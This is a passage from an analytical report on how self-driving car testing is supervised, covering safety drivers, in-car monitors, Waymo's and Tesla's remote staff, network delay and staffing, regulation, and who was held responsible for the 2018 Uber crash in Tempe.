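If an ADS detects a serious fault, or conditions it wasn't designed for, it should stop the car safely without human help. SAE calls this stopped state a "minimal risk condition". The car needs enough backup braking, steering, computing and electrical power to finish the manoeuvre after the main equipment fails. The ADS also has to choose where to stop. Stopping in the lane is simple but may cause a rear-end crash or block an ambulance. Pulling over clears the road but requires the ADS to correctly identify what is around and beneath the car, which Cruise's system failed to do when its car dragged a pedestrian.

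In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers that a vehicle unable to deal safely with first responders is a danger to the public, but the letter set no performance standard and named no company, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The agency has also proposed brake rules for vehicles without pedals. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that these vehicles would need an on-board system to control the brakes, so they could not depend entirely on braking signals from outside.

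Operating limits, most of all a speed limit, help even when the software never detects a pedestrian, whereas a safe stop does not. The AAA Foundation has estimated that a pedestrian hit at 23 mph has about a 10% risk of dying, compared with 50% at 42 mph.

Testing only in daylight can also avoid a lot of danger, since most pedestrian deaths happen after dark. But a company that does this learns little about how its cars will perform at night, so it should treat the first night drives almost as a new programme.

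Software can reliably keep a car inside a mapped area or under 25 mph. A ban on driving in fog or glare is harder to enforce because the car must first recognise those conditions, which Tesla's FSD often failed to do in the crashes NHTSA is investigating.

### Rules for test crews

The main guidance for testing with safety drivers is SAE J3018, first published in 2015. It covers drivers' training and workload and recommends moving from easier to harder tests in stages. In November 2019, the month the NTSB adopted its Tempe report, an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, published a best practice for selecting, training and overseeing safety drivers. Both documents are voluntary. Most of the evidence for the measures below comes from other settings or from single crashes.

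A second employee can watch the road and the driver. This makes it less likely that nobody is watching the road, but both people can come to trust the software. In a 2001 flight-simulator study, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews made about as many errors from over-relying on automation as pilots flying alone. The second person may therefore do more to stop the driver from watching television than to catch software errors.

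Shift limits and required breaks have better experimental support, but companies set them too loosely to prevent the loss of attention measured in laboratory studies, known as the vigilance decrement. Uber later required a break after two hours of driving, although the decrement is usually complete within 35 minutes. A two-person crew could swap seats every half hour, which would give each person a change of task without taking the car out of service.

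Regular review of cabin video makes a phone ban credible. Suppose a driver uses a phone on one shift in five. If a manager reviews one randomly chosen shift a month, the habit has a 26% chance of going undiscovered for six months. With weekly reviews, the chance falls to 0.3%. But a manager sees the phone use only after it has happened. Locking phones in the boot would prevent it, and wouldn't depend on anyone watching the video.

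Staged release limits the harm from new software. A company tries each version in simulation and on a closed course, then in a few cars on easy roads, and finally across the fleet. This catches common faults much better than rare ones. If a new version drives *n* miles without a dangerous error, the company can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n* per mile. To show that errors are rarer than one per 100,000 miles, it would need to drive about 300,000 miles without one. Ten cars driving 100 miles a day each would take 300 days, and few companies will wait that long for each update.

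A company should therefore write down its criteria for grounding the fleet before the wider release, because managers who want to meet a deadline can always find reasons to treat the latest incident as a one-off. The company might stop all its cars if one hits a person, or if safety drivers have to brake for more than a set number of pedestrians the software missed. The second criterion uses near misses, which federal crash reports leave out.

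### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A company running a test fleet might claim that the driver and software together will avoid pedestrians at least as well as a careful human driver. It would then have to support each part of that claim with data, including the probability that the driver will catch a software error.

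UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover and calls for independent assessment. Under the standard, the company should choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption in the safety case and keep checking them once the cars are on the road. The standard sets no maximum crash rate. It was written for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it is most useful to a company preparing to remove its safety drivers, while J3018 is suited to earlier testing with those drivers.

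The best argument for safety cases is that they force a company to state assumptions it might otherwise never examine. Uber's programme assumed that one person would reliably catch whatever the software couldn't handle, and a competent assessor would have asked for proof. But a company can write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. They had in effect become complacent, much as safety drivers do about software.

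### What became of the NTSB's recommendations

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments, including how each company monitors its safety drivers (NTSB, 2019). NHTSA has not required the assessments or evaluated them.

NHTSA came closest in January 2025, when it proposed a programme called AV STEP, which would have been voluntary, unlike the NTSB's proposal. Companies would have applied to join and submitted independent assessments, and the agency would have published information about their operations (NHTSA, 2025). In return, the companies could have received exemptions from some vehicle standards.

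Carmakers objected to parts of the proposal. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) asked who would count as an acceptable independent assessor and wanted changes to the limits on safety drivers. It also warned that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits for most applicants. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, wanted the programme to be mandatory. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026, partly because it expected few companies to take part, according to Crowell & Moring. Low participation is a reasonable objection to a voluntary programme, but it doesn't apply to the mandatory one the NTSB had recommended.

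The NTSB wanted Arizona to require an application for testing automated vehicles and to have experts review it. The state's 2021 law on automated vehicles instead focuses on cars without a human driver, whose operators must file a plan for dealing with police. The NTSB also asked the association of state motor vehicle agencies to urge every state to adopt the same application and review, but the association cannot require states to do so.

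Its last recommendation was that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, a formal process for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, before testing had returned to anything near its former scale.

State rules differ widely. Since 2014, California has required a permit, trained test drivers and $5 million in insurance or equivalent cover. Texas began to require state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles in 2026, and a company must certify that its vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS fails. The Texas requirement doesn't apply to cars with a safety driver aboard, such as those in the Avride crashes.

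NHTSA is working on a permanent rule for reporting crashes that involve an ADS or Level 2 system, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). The rule would improve the record of what went wrong, but companies would still not have to show NHTSA in advance how they plan to keep their safety drivers attentive.

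## Passenger-seat monitors and remote staff

Most companies that take the person out of the driver's seat still employ someone to help the software. A passenger-seat monitor can see the road but can only stop the car. A remote assistant sees the road through the car's cameras, usually only after the car sends a request for help. A remote driver can steer and brake, but the network delays both the video she receives and the commands she sends.

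### A monitor with a stop button

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in every car. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs, 2026) describes a trained monitor in the front passenger seat. According to ArenaEV (2025), the service then counted as a higher level of automation, which changed how Tesla had to report its crashes.

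Like a safety driver, a monitor notices problems by looking through the windscreen and has to judge whether the car is about to brake. Pressing a button may be quicker than moving a foot to a pedal, but the benefit depends on how hard the car then brakes. From 30 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 42 feet, while one that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 98 feet. The gentler stop adds as much distance as an extra 1.3 seconds of reaction time.

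A stop button is the wrong control for some errors. If the car drifts towards a van in the next lane, as Avride's cars did, a safety driver can steer it back, but a monitor in the passenger seat can only slow it while it is still moving sideways.

Tesla's monitors have used the button, but Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company knows how many crashes they prevented. In the first eight months, with monitors aboard for most of the driving, the Austin cars had 14 reported crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the newsletter writer Motorhead (2026) counts 24 crashes without monitors in nearly two million miles through September, or about one every 80,000 miles.

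Those figures don't show that the monitors were useless. Tesla changed its software and added cities between the two periods, and both counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

Tesla began removing its monitors on 22 January 2026. By September it had removed them from most of its operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). Some monitors stayed, and AutoGuide describes a Cybercab that drove into a flooded pothole in August with one aboard. Tesla had disclosed 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July and 3.1 million by 18 October, so it drove nearly nine-tenths of its disclosed miles without monitors in less than three months.

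### Remote assistance at Waymo

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often those staff help the vehicles, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). In Aurora's reply, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compared the people who support the company's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Only Tesla told Markey that its staff sometimes drive a vehicle remotely on public roads.

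Waymo's letter to Markey, dated 17 February, describes an exchange that normally runs as follows:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request, sometimes even though it could proceed safely alone.
2. Waymo's system finds a free agent with the right certification for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers. The task may be as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean, or may involve suggesting a path around an obstacle.
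4. The car decides whether to use the answer, and the agent returns to a shared pool.

The average exchange takes "a matter of seconds", and the car stays in control throughout. Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the situation on its own before the agent answers.

Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time. Roughly half of its agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. A specialised team based entirely in the United States handles collisions and deals with the police.

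Markey's office objected to the Philippine centres, partly because staff there need only a local driving licence. Waymo replied that it trains them on the road rules where its cars operate and recertifies all agents every six months. It also measures agents' accuracy and response time. Measuring response time is reasonable when cars are waiting, but it could encourage agents to answer before they have looked properly.

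### What network delay costs

Waymo's network delay figures are median times for a message to travel one way between the car and the agent. Markey's office collected the other figures.

| Company | One-way delay | Distance covered at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | 4 to 5 feet, 18 feet at worst |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | 5.5 feet |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 7 feet |
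| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | 9 feet |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | 11 feet and 3 feet |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | 12 feet |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed | |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey saw serious risks in this spread. It cited research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody has established how long a delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

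For remote assistance, network delay is probably a smaller problem than the agent's response time. Having the agent in the Philippines adds about 0.2 seconds to the round trip, whereas any agent takes several seconds to read the scene and answer. In three seconds, a person walking at 3 mph covers 13 feet, more than the width of a lane, so a path that was clear when the agent looked may no longer be clear. The car therefore has to check the path again before it moves. Waymo says its cars do this, and points to a video in which one waits before following a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it.

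### Pedestrians the car has not noticed

A remote assistant can correct an error only if the car asks about it, the agent answers correctly and the answer arrives in time. The catch probability is therefore

(chance that the car asks) × (chance that the answer is right) × (chance that it arrives in time).

If the software has missed a pedestrian entirely, the first term is zero, so better training or a faster network makes no difference. If it has noticed something but isn't sure what it is, the last term is usually close to zero, because a car three seconds from a pedestrian can't wait several seconds for advice. Waymo acknowledges in its letter that its requests "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance" and that its agents don't watch the cars in case they need to intervene.

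A company could pay remote staff to watch continuously, but they would struggle to stay attentive, as safety drivers do, and would see the road through cameras with a delay. Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026), though they have since loosened the rule. An operator who divides attention equally among three vehicles watches each for only a third of the time.

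Remote staff can do more for a pedestrian after a collision. They can call 911, as an agent did for the child in Santa Monica. If someone had looked at the video before Cruise's car moved off in 2023, the car might not have dragged the woman underneath it. But according to Waymo's letter, its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision "with or without" confirmation from staff, so a person may not check before the car moves.

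### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin came to a school bus that was picking up children, with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car stopped and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident but does not explain the agent's mistake or give a probable cause. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

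Markey's office asked whether a slow connection or the lack of a US licence had contributed. Neither explanation is convincing, because the agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and a fraction of a second's delay matters little when the bus is standing still. The office's better question was why the car followed bad advice it was supposed to be able to reject.

The car can reject a suggested path if it sees a cyclist there, because it has its own evidence of the danger. It has much less to go on when it asks a person to identify something it is unsure about. It could still weigh the answer against its own estimate. Suppose that the car is 90% sure the bus's signals are active, and that agents answer such questions wrongly once in 100 times. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

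(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%.

That risk is far too high for driving past a school bus. If a second agent also answered "No", and their mistakes were independent, the risk would fall to about 0.1%. Asking a second agent when the first contradicts the car's own estimate would take a few seconds, while the car is already stopped.

Waymo's December 2025 recall (25E-084), which covered 3,067 vehicles, concerned a different fault. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), the software could determine that a car stopped for a bus was blocking the bus, and then make the car drive on to get out of the way. Waymo had finished updating the software by 17 November, two months before the agent's wrong answer.

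NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026 after incidents that followed that update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, the same number that received the fix according to RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026). Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, The Straits Times reported. The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 25 March in which a Waymo passed a bus in Austin, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). NHTSA wants to find out what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). If remote agents' answers caused several of them, better bus-detection software would prevent those only if it also made the cars ask for help less often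 or check the answers.

### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's remote staff also start by responding to requests from the car or a rider. They can suggest a route, move the car a short distance forwards or backwards, or change its path. Tesla's letter to Markey, dated 26 March 2026, says they can drive the car directly in rare cases, after everything else has failed. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and it then limits them to 10 mph.

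These limits make network delay manageable. If video and commands each take 150 milliseconds and the driver reacts in one second, a car at 10 mph travels 19 feet before it starts to brake, about four of them because of the network. At 45 mph, the same network delay would add 20 feet. But a remote driver's job is to move a car that is already stuck, and the limits prevent her from taking over at 30 mph to save a pedestrian the software has missed.

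Tesla has reported five crashes that happened while a person was driving the car remotely. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three, and UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026) adds the two from August.

| Date | City | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Kerb and metal fence | 8 mph |
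| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | Hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster | 1 mph |

Electrek pointed out that every remote intervention in a crash report had ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out the successful ones, and Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff drive remotely.

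A poor view probably explains the slowest crashes better than network delay does. At 1 mph, a car moves about five inches during a round-trip delay of 0.3 seconds. Judging a gap of a few inches through cameras is hard even with no delay.

A safety monitor was also in the car in the first two crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* (2026) places the monitor behind the wheel, while Jacobs's account of the Austin fleet places monitors in the passenger seat. In each crash, two people were responsible for a slow-moving car that hit a stationary object. Each may have relied on the other, but the published accounts don't establish this.

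These cases can be hard to spot in the federal data. Motorhead found that two of the five reports did not list a remote operator in the driver field, and that all five recorded the automated system as engaged. Readers could learn that a person was driving only from the written narratives.

Waymo has a more limited tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo told Markey that it had never used the tool outside training.

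### What Tesla's safety report leaves out

Tesla's October 2026 safety report covers only the 3.1 million miles its robotaxis drove with no employee aboard, so it excludes all driving in the Bay Area (TecnoAndroid, *Robotaxi Tesla*, 2026).

Tesla's report includes crashes in which a remote operator was helping or driving, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). But Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact, so it left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and somebody went to hospital. The rule is a reasonable way to separate crashes the robotaxi caused from those it didn't, but it wouldn't count a pedestrian hurt when another car swerved because a robotaxi stopped suddenly.

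Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. Unless that estimate uses the same first-contact rule, the comparison is biased in Tesla's favour. Tesla also estimates that human drivers would have had only 0.52 collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, so its own count of zero is even weaker evidence than Waymo's benchmark implied.

### How many agents a fleet needs

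The number of agents a company needs depends on the number of vehicles *N*, the requests each makes per hour *r*, and the hours an agent spends on each request *s*. On average,

*N* × *r* × *s*

agents are busy. Waymo (2026) had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty in February. Suppose, since the company won't give its request rate, that each car asks for help twice an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. An average of 50 agents are then busy, but requests arrive at random, so the company needs more than 50 to prevent long queues. The table uses the standard formula for call centres.

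| Agents on duty | Share of requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 84% | 25 seconds |
| 55 | 38% | 2.3 seconds |
| 60 | 12% | 0.4 seconds |
| 70 | 0.5% | Under 0.01 seconds |

With 60 agents, each covers 50 cars and the average wait is under half a second. A fleet of 20 identical cars would need two agents, one for every ten cars, to keep the average wait under a second. A company can therefore raise its ratio of vehicles to agents just by growing, without improving its software.

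Waymo's 70 remote agents for 3,000 vehicles are too few to drive the cars remotely, but enough to help each car several times a trip. The cars covered more than four million miles a week, which at an average of 20 mph would require about 1,200 remote drivers at all times. If 70 agents are on duty at all times, they can give each of the 400,000 weekly rides about 106 seconds of attention, enough for three 30-second requests. Human Progress argued that the staffing shows Waymo's software handles the vast majority of situations without human input, but the ratio is compatible with both rare and frequent requests for help.

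### The San Francisco power cut

Requests for remote help are fairly easy to staff for when they arrive at random, because busy moments in one place coincide with quiet ones elsewhere, but a power cut makes many cars request help at once. In December 2025, a power cut put traffic lights out across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars froze and blocked other vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked staff to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog.

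In the staffing example, suppose a blackout affects 1,000 of the 3,000 cars, and each affected car stops to ask for help after every five minutes of driving instead of every 30. Requests rise from 100 a minute to about 267, but the 70 agents can answer only 140. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that new requests fall to 140 a minute. By then, each request takes about seven minutes, including the wait, and about 570 of the 1,000 affected cars are stopped at any moment.

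If the agents answer requests in order, the other 2,000 cars also wait seven minutes per request, even in cities with working traffic lights. A shared pool of agents is efficient on a normal day, but a local failure can delay the whole fleet unless the company reserves some agents for other cities.

Keeping up with the cars' requests would take at least 134 agents, nearly twice the usual number, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of requests the cars send is cheaper. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with dead signals more decisively. That should reduce blockages, but it also removes a human check at junctions where pedestrians have lost their signals too.

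### Rules for remote staff

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, as Markey's office noted. The four places compared below also regulate different things.

| Place | Who must be available | Requirements for that person |
|---|---|---|
| California | A remote operator with a communication link to each driverless test car | Training by the company and the right class of driving licence |
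| Texas | A support specialist whom emergency services can reach while the car is operating | None specified |
| United Kingdom | A licensed operator that detects and responds to problems on journeys with no responsible person aboard | Detailed regulations to follow |
| Germany | A "technical supervisor" who can approve manoeuvres and switch the system off | A technical qualification and a driving licence |

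California checks remote staff more closely than Texas does. Nuro told Markey in a letter that the California DMV reviews the company's remote assistants based in the state and adds them to Nuro's permits. Since July 2026, California has also required driverless cars to have a two-way voice link so that police and firefighters at the scene can talk to remote staff.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system that licenses the operating company and makes it responsible for overseeing journeys. The government expects to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Separately, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government in 2023 to ban remote driving from abroad, because British authorities would struggle to enforce the law against someone overseas.

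Germany's 2021 law does not require the technical supervisor to watch each vehicle continuously. A separate regulation has allowed remote driving in approved areas since December 2025, as a five-year trial.

None of the four appears to set a maximum number of vehicles per remote worker. German law requires a vehicle to refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if a supervisor has approved it, and to bring itself to a safe stop. Waymo describes a similar safeguard. Such safeguards work only if the vehicle recognises the danger, and the car in Austin had requested help because it could not identify with confidence what it had detected.

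## Who is held responsible when supervision fails

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, is the only person convicted over Elaine Herzberg's death. Prosecutors never charged Uber, although the company had decided how the software would brake, how many people sat in the car and how often anyone checked the cabin video.

### What happened to Uber and Vasquez

Ten days after the crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter on confidential terms. Their claim never went to trial, so no jury decided how much the company was to blame.

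The Maricopa County Attorney's office would normally have handled the criminal case, but it had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so neighbouring Yavapai County took over. In March 2019, the Yavapai prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" against Uber as a company and returned the question of Vasquez's liability to Maricopa County. The NTSB adopted its report on Uber's safety culture eight months after that decision.

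Broadly, Arizona law lets prosecutors charge a company for a crime that its senior managers authorised or recklessly tolerated. Uber's managers knew that 18 drivers had broken the rule on phone use, and they rarely looked for others, which would support a charge. But they had dismissed or retrained every driver they caught, which would weaken it. Proving what a manager knew and tolerated is also much harder than proving where a driver was looking.

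Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court can reduce to a misdemeanour if she completes probation.

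At the hearing, prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to watch the road, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that once Uber put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

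Her lawyers also claimed that she had been looking at a work phone on her right knee, not at the television show. The phone was open to a messaging program that Uber's staff used, they said, and the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat. If so, Uber's own messages were distracting her. But Vasquez had earlier told investigators that she was using the car's tablet.

Because of the plea, no jury tested these accounts. Vasquez had two earlier felony convictions, and Arizona generally imposes longer sentences on repeat offenders, so she had good reason to avoid a trial even if she thought she might win.

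### Why NTSB named the driver first

The NTSB's board voted 3–0 that the probable cause of the collision was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, with Uber's failures as contributing factors. But its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the collision as "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not made safety its priority, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car Crash Death* (2019). IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes him calling the errors of both the driver and the software "symptoms of a deeper problem".

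NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, applied the term "automation complacency" to Uber itself in a statement attached to the agency's report, because the company had removed the second employee from its test vehicles when testing seemed to be going well.

Marc Green, who has worked as an expert witness, argues in *Death By Uber 4* that if the driver's behaviour was a symptom, it seems odd to call it the cause. He thinks investigators tend to blame the last human who could have prevented a crash, because that person's mistake is close to the impact in time and place. He cites a 2009 review of 27 accidents investigated by the NTSB, in which the agency had named a person as the cause in 26. He also finds the practice inconsistent, since Herzberg's crossing and the software's errors came just as late as Vasquez's inattention.

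The NTSB could have worded its finding on the Uber crash differently. Two months earlier, it had ruled on a 2018 crash in Culver City, California, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine. It included both the driver's inattention and Autopilot's design in the probable cause of that crash, because the design "permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task", according to Hawkins (2019), in *Tesla’s Autopilot lulled driver into a state of ‘inattention’ in 2018 freeway crash*. Uber's staffing and lax checks also let its driver disengage. The NTSB may have treated the two cases differently because Uber had forbidden phones and trained Vasquez to watch the road, whereas the Tesla driver was an ordinary owner.

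By regulation, NTSB investigations do not assign fault, so in principle the order of the causes should not affect anyone's liability. But readers treat the order as a ranking. Newsday, reporting on the plea hearing, called Vasquez's failure the "main cause", a phrase NTSB had not used.

Green goes too far in concluding that Vasquez's looking away had no effect on the outcome. He argues that very few supervisors would have avoided Herzberg even if they had been watching the road, because it was dim, she was in an unexpected place and months of uneventful driving slow people's reactions. But the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight would have stopped in time. In Volvo's test-track experiments, 55 of 76 supervisors avoided an object that the car did not respond to. Their task was easier, since they had supervised for only half an hour, but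 their result makes it hard to believe that almost nobody could have reacted in time at Tempe.

He also treats the Uber car as a Level 3 vehicle that should have warned Vasquez several seconds before she had to act. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises the similar question of whether anyone could be expected to respond instantly. But Uber's drivers were supposed to watch the road continuously and take over without an alert.

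Green is more persuasive when he asks who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the crash. He names Uber and Herzberg. Herzberg could have waited for the car to pass, but she had only seconds to judge its speed and may have been impaired. Uber had months to act, and Green notes that one of its engineers had raised safety concerns a few days before the crash.

### The case against the safety driver

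The argument for blaming Vasquez is that she knew her job was to watch the road, was able to do it, and chose to look at a phone instead.

Few people dispute that Vasquez knew she shouldn't watch television while driving. Uber had trained her, and its rules banned phones. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, a magazine feature about Vasquez, describes a poster in Uber's garage that showed a driver staring at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait". Uber did not have drivers sign the phone ban separately until after the crash, but a driver hardly needs to sign a form to know not to watch television at the wheel.

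Green is probably right that nobody can concentrate fully on the same road for 73 trips, so whether Vasquez was able to do the job depends on how much concentration it required. To see Herzberg, she only had to avoid looking down for five seconds at a time. Most drivers manage that on every journey, though they are usually steering rather than supervising an automated car.

The research on attention still matters, because a conscientious driver in her seat would also have missed some things. If such a driver would be inattentive for a share *a* of the shift, and a distracted driver is inattentive for a larger share *b*, then the proportion of the distracted driver's risk that comes from her own misconduct is

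(*b* − *a*)/*b*.

Vasquez looked down for 34% of the drive. If a conscientious driver would have been inattentive for 10% of it, about 70% of the risk came from her conduct and the rest from the job. If the conscientious driver's figure is 25%, her share falls to about a quarter. Nobody has measured how inattentive conscientious safety drivers are over months of work, so neither Green nor the prosecutors can support their position with a figure.

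Her lawyers disputed the third premise, that she chose to look at a phone for her own purposes. Streaming records show that the programme was playing, but not that she was watching it. Police thought she was, partly because the cabin video shows her looking down and appearing to smile or laugh. This evidence is fairly strong, and starting a television show before a drive is a decision rather than a lapse of attention.

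Vasquez therefore deserves some blame, even though drivers in her position predictably look away. Their employer is more responsible because the misconduct is predictable, but the drivers are not excused. Similarly, a security manager who lets a shop stay unlocked all night has failed at his job, but a burglar who walks in is still guilty. The outcome in Arizona is weak because the criminal courts considered only the driver's responsibility.

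### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

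Her 2019 paper of that name draws on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, operators misread the state of the reactor partly because an indicator light showed that a valve had been sent a signal to close, not that it had closed. On Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Early public accounts of both accidents focused on human error.

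The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's term. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and enough time to use them, so she had much more control than the term suggests. But she had no say over the one-second braking delay, the missing alert or the decision to send her out alone. The term fits Avride's operators better. By the company's own account, its software could change lanes with too little warning for them to respond, so blaming them for those crashes would shift responsibility away from a fault in the software.

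The usual objection to excusing operators is that they would have less reason to watch the road. If the company is always held responsible for a crash, a bored operator risks less by picking up a phone. The objection is serious because failing to notice a pedestrian mostly harms the pedestrian rather than the operator.

Prosecution after a death is a weak deterrent because very few lapses lead to a death. In the earlier example of a driver who looks away a third of the time, a software error coincides with a lapse only about once in 30 weeks of full-time work, and most errors kill nobody. If a driver used a phone on one shift in five, weekly reviews of cabin video would catch it after about five weeks on average. A company can therefore enforce the duty to watch through ordinary discipline, before anyone is hurt.

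Fear of blame can also discourage people from reporting mistakes. To encourage reporting, US aviation usually spares pilots a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA programme. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. A similar rule could protect a safety driver from dismissal if she reported that her mind had wandered when the car nearly hit someone, but not if she had been streaming television.

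### Do drivers feel responsible?

The reply to Elish assumes that legally responsible drivers will feel responsible and act on it. Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested what affects that feeling in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026). They put 24 people, aged 23 to 36, in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back.

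Each participant made one drive without automation and eight with it, along a country road at a fixed 31 mph. In every automated drive, the car overtook slower traffic and at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The participants could steer but not brake. In half the automated drives, the person and the software turned the wheel together throughout. In the other half, the software gave up control when the person pushed hard enough, and took it back later.

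After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 how responsible they had felt. The researchers expected higher ratings when people intervened more often or moved the car further from the software's planned path, but the data supported neither prediction.

The participants' written answers suggest other influences. Some felt less responsible on monotonous stretches, when their hands were off the wheel, or when they thought the car could finish the manoeuvre without them. Danger and distrust of the software made people feel more responsible. One participant recognised being the responsible party even when the car was in control.

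George and colleagues call their results preliminary. With only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect, and all of them were students or researchers at one university. The participants also knew the automation might fail, and it failed in every automated drive, whereas a real driver may go months without seeing an error. The study therefore can't show whether legal responsibility makes drivers watch more carefully.

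People reacted faster to the sudden swerve when they shared the steering with the software than when control passed back and forth, which suggests that the design of the controls matters. Companies may do more to help drivers intervene in time by keeping them involved in the steering than by reminding them that they are liable.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Civil courts can divide responsibility between a driver and a company, which the Arizona prosecution did not do. The clearest example is *Benavides v. Tesla*, which a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025.

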